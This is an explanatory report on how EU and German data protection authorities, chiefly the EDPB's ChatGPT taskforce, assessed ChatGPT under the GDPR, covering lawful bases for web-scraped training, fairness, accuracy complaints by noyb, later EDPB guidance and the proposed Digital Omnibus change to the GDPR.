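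While the question remained open, the authorities recommended caution. The ULD advised organisations to start with uses that involve no personal data. The HBDI told them not to use an AI application while they had fundamental doubts about its lawfulness. Read strictly, this would have excluded ChatGPT from most offices in Hesse. The HBDI disclosed at the end of the chapter containing this advice that ChatGPT had written one of the paragraphs. The prompt contained no personal data, and the HBDI judged the result rather vague but not fundamentally wrong.

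## The European taskforce on ChatGPT and its 2024 report

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023, the day Roßnagel opened his inquiry in Hesse. Italy had acted alone two weeks earlier. Spain's data protection authority then asked the EDPB to look at ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo, and announced its own preliminary investigation on 13 April. OpenAI had no lead data protection authority, so several countries could have investigated the same chatbot and reached different results. Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) called the taskforce a potentially important first step towards a common policy, and recalled the German commissioner's remark that Germany could follow Italy.

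At first the taskforce was only a forum for national authorities to cooperate and exchange information about possible action against OpenAI. It could not fine the company or ban its service. On 16 January 2024 the EDPB made the mandate more specific, according to its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). Besides exchanging information, the members were to coordinate what they told the public about their cases and "swiftly identify" the issues that needed a common approach. The EDPB also decided to publish the interim results. A month later Ireland's authority became the lead authority for OpenAI, but several national investigations were still open.

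In February 2025 the EDPB widened the taskforce's remit from ChatGPT to enforcing data protection law against AI in general. *AI companies see EU data protection authorities set up AI enforcement task force* (Bertuzzi, 2025) noted that the decision followed Italy's urgent ban on DeepSeek. The EDPB (2025) also announced a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. Both bodies coordinate the national authorities, which still decide the cases.

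The EDPB adopted the report on 23 May 2024 and published it the next day. It contains "preliminary views" that do not prejudge any authority's own investigation, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The taskforce described its positions as a common denominator, so a stricter authority could still go further. The taskforce did not rule that OpenAI had broken the law, but Verdict (2024) reported that OpenAI's method of collecting training data was "still not compliant" with EU rules, a question the taskforce had left open.

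### The legal basis for training

Like the German authorities, the taskforce examined each use of personal data separately. The Irish law firm Philip Lee lists the five stages that the taskforce distinguished:

- collecting training data, by web scraping (copying web pages automatically) or by reusing existing datasets;
- preparing the data, for example by filtering them;
- training the model;
- receiving users' prompts and producing answers;
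- training ChatGPT further on those prompts.

The first three stages mostly affect people who have no dealings with OpenAI. The last involves OpenAI's users, whom the company can inform and offer an opt-out. The law firm Ashurst notes in its *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* that OpenAI relied on legitimate interest in both situations.

A company has to meet three conditions to rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB explains them at more length in a later draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026):

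1. **Interest.** The company must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, as opposed to speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can be one.
2. **Necessity.** Processing personal data must serve that interest, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less. A company that could train as good a model on a narrower collection of pages fails here.
3. **Balance.** Whether people's rights outweigh the company's interest depends on how private the data are, what could happen to people as a result, and what use of their data they could reasonably expect.

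The balance is the hardest condition for a company that scrapes the web to meet. Someone who asked for advice in a public forum in 2009 could expect strangers to read the post, but could hardly expect a company to train a chatbot on it. Safeguards can improve a company's position. For example, the taskforce said OpenAI could define precisely what it collects and leave out certain kinds of data or certain sources, such as public social media profiles. It should also delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training, according to a passage quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, adds that OpenAI has to prove that its safeguards work.

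Taken literally, the demand to delete or anonymise personal data would have required OpenAI to remove every identifiable person from its training data, and ChatGPT could not then have named the German chancellor. The taskforce presumably did not want that, but it did not explain how much personal data a company may keep, or about whom.

The German authorities had asked about sensitive data in their second list. The Article 9 exception that comes closest to fitting web scraping covers sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The taskforce read this narrowly, requiring that the person meant to publish the information and took a clear step to do so. Public access to the page is not enough. A woman who writes about her cancer on an open blog under her own name probably meets this test, but a patient whose name is on a list that a clinic put online by mistake does not.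 A scraper that copies millions of pages can't examine each one, so the taskforce suggested filtering out sensitive data during collection or immediately afterwards.

### Fairness and transparency

Under the GDPR's fairness principle, a company may not process personal data in ways that are unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. The taskforce concluded that OpenAI therefore may not shift its own responsibility to users, as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) also reported. For example, a doctor might paste in a patient's letter under terms of service that make users responsible for whatever they type. If ChatGPT later repeats part of the letter to a stranger, OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing out that the doctor broke the terms, which the patient never accepted. A company that opens a chatbot to the public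 has to assume that people will eventually enter personal data.

The doctor, like the office worker in Kelber's statement, also remains responsible. The taskforce's conclusion only means that OpenAI cannot use the doctor's mistake to excuse its own.

The taskforce was more lenient on transparency. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from somebody else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The taskforce accepted that a company that scrapes the web usually cannot inform each person. The company may then have to publish the information instead, as the Garante had demanded of OpenAI in April 2023. The exception does not cover ChatGPT's own users, whom OpenAI can easily reach, so OpenAI must tell them clearly that it may train on what they type.

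### Accuracy, and a false date of birth

In April 2024 noyb, a data protection organisation in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained about OpenAI to Austria's data protection authority and asked it to investigate. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI told him it could not correct the error. DailyAI wrongly called the complaint a lawsuit.

A date of birth is a good test of accuracy because it is either right or wrong. A wrong date is still personal data, since otherwise nobody could demand a correction. A model can produce a wrong date without having seen one on a web page, because a plausible date can be the most likely continuation of "was born on" even if the model has learned nothing about that person's birthday.

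Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. A historical archive, for example, may keep an old address that would be an error in a customer database. OpenAI could therefore make a serious argument that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce convincing text and that nobody promised facts. The taskforce accepted that training does not necessarily aim at factual accuracy, but it also considered that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers, including those about people, as "factually accurate", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The accuracy principle therefore applies to those answers, whatever OpenAI's aim in training the model.

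According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce wanted OpenAI to warn users that an answer may be "biased or made up" even when it reads well. The taskforce said this transparency helped avoid misunderstandings but was "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The same warning appears under correct and false dates, so readers can't tell which to check. If a journalist copies the date into an article, the article's readers don't see the warning. The warning also doesn't correct the man's birthday, which ChatGPT still gets wrong.

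A false answer is not necessarily a breach. The GDPR requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, and any system that writes freely about people will make some errors. The taskforce did not set an acceptable error rate or list the steps that would be enough. News reports that ChatGPT failed the EU's accuracy standards therefore slightly overstated the taskforce's findings. The authorities had rejected the warning as a defence but had not decided whether OpenAI's other measures were adequate.

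The man can ask OpenAI to correct his date of birth or erase it. OpenAI suggested that people ask for erasure when correction was not feasible because of ChatGPT's technical complexity. The taskforce did not say outright whether this was lawful, but it insisted that people must be able to exercise their rights easily and that "technical impossibility" does not justify a breach of the GDPR. It reasoned that a company has to build data protection into a product from the design stage onwards.

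OpenAI can suppress the error with a filter that stops ChatGPT from answering when somebody asks for this man's date of birth, although he asked for the date to be corrected. The filter prevents most of the harm, since a false date does little damage if nobody sees it. But a narrow filter may miss an indirect question, such as how old he was when the Berlin Wall fell, and a broad one may block everything about him, which is a real loss for a public figure.

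A July 2026 commentary in the National Law Review objects to output filters in general because the data remain in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This matters less for a made-up birthday than for a leaked diagnosis, because the weights may not contain a fixed "fact" about the birthday to remove. Suppression seems acceptable for someone who only wants the error to disappear, but it is not a correction, and the GDPR gives people a right to both.

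In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The story included true details about his family and his home town. ChatGPT could search the web by then, and it no longer repeated the accusation. Taking facts from a current web page may be the most practical way to correct a chatbot's answer without retraining the model. But noyb argued that the false information could still be inside the model.

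### Whether scraping for training is lawful

The taskforce set out the test for legitimate interest but did not apply it to OpenAI. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI and privacy law, called this the elephant in the room. The TechRadar article *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* quotes her argument that the EDPB should either explain why legitimate interest works differently for companies that scrape the web or make them comply with the ordinary rules.

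The taskforce had good formal reasons not to rule on OpenAI, because national investigations were open, OpenAI had a right to be heard in them, and a coordinating group has no power to decide them. It may also have lacked the facts, given that Germany's authorities had needed a second list of questions. But it could have given a clearer answer without a ruling, by describing a kind of scraping that would normally pass the test and a kind that would fail. Such examples would have fit its mandate, which was to identify quickly the issues that needed a common approach. The EDPB published examples of this kind two years later.

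Before that, the EDPB (2024) adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models on 17 December 2024, in response to a request from the Irish authority. The Opinion confirmed that legitimate interest can in principle be a basis for developing and using a model. It also listed what authorities may consider in the balancing test, but left the result to "the specific circumstances of each case". The Board warned that scraping without sufficient safeguards can have significant effects on people, because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many of them. The Opinion thus rejected the positions that scraping for training is always unlawful and that it needs no justification, but did not determine whether ChatGPT's training had been lawful.

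The draft guidelines of 7 July 2026 are more concrete. The EDPB considers consent an unlikely basis for scraping, and a website operator's failure to block scrapers does not count as consent from its users. Companies should leave out sites whose operators clearly object, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. When a platform prohibits scraping, its users cannot reasonably expect companies to train on their posts.

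Two of the EDPB's examples show where it would draw the line. A company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, and takes no measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company developing a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it:

- uses only freely accessible pages whose content the people concerned have clearly made public themselves;
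- respects copyright holders' objections;
- limits the model's tendency to memorise and repeat its training data;
- restricts problematic output;
- helps people exercise their rights;
- names its sources in a public privacy policy.

An ordinary crawl of the web does not meet the first of these conditions, because it also picks up what newspapers, employers and neighbours have written about people. Such a crawl may still be lawful, since the EDPB gave an example of acceptable practice and did not set a minimum. But most large language models in use probably fall between the two examples, where the authorities still have to weigh each case.

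The EDPB also proposed a way to deal with sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident despite its filters. It drew on GC and Others, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". An AI company could benefit from similar reasoning if it did not intend to collect the data, could not reliably detect them in advance, and worked to keep them out of the model's answers. It would have to delete any it found in its datasets and keep monitoring the output. The National Law Review questions the comparison, because a search engine can undo the harm, whereas a trained model keeps the data. The EDPB itself counts the difficulty of deleting data from a trained model as a consequence for people that weighs against the company.

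On accuracy, the draft goes a little beyond the 2024 report. If a company expects its model to produce personal data, the output should comply with the accuracy principle. The EDPB recommends using reliable sources, recording the scraping date, and checking samples before training. These steps would help against outdated or badly sourced facts, but less against a birthday the model has made up.

The guidelines are not yet final. The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still had only the first version.

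### The proposal to change the GDPR

Legislators may answer the question before the EDPB does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR that recognises AI training as a legitimate interest. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported this in February 2026, provided that safeguards were added. The member states were more hostile at first and opposed the article in a compromise text in April. The news agency Agence Europe reported this under the title *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

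The clause became possible again within six months, when the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that includes it as Article 88bis. The clause would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent, when they develop or operate AI. As KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out, many providers already rely on this basis, and the clause would put a disputed practice into law.

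How much this would change depends on what happens to the balancing test. If the clause only confirms that a company may invoke legitimate interest, it adds little to Opinion 28/2024. noyb's *AI* (2026) reads it as an automatic assumption that the company's interest prevails, which Schrems calls "digital expropriation". Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes a less drastic rule, under which Article 6 remains the legal basis and people keep their right to object. The Council added references to that right and to companies' general duty to comply with the GDPR, but noyb is correct that both would apply anyway. The accuracy principle is a separate requirement, so the man with the wrong birthday could complain even on noyb's reading.

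Accounts of Germany's position also differ. According to noyb, the Council approved the clause with German support, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. Both may be right, since a government can support one clause of a package it rejects, and the German objections Rudl describes concern cookie rules and a missing impact assessment.

None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission.
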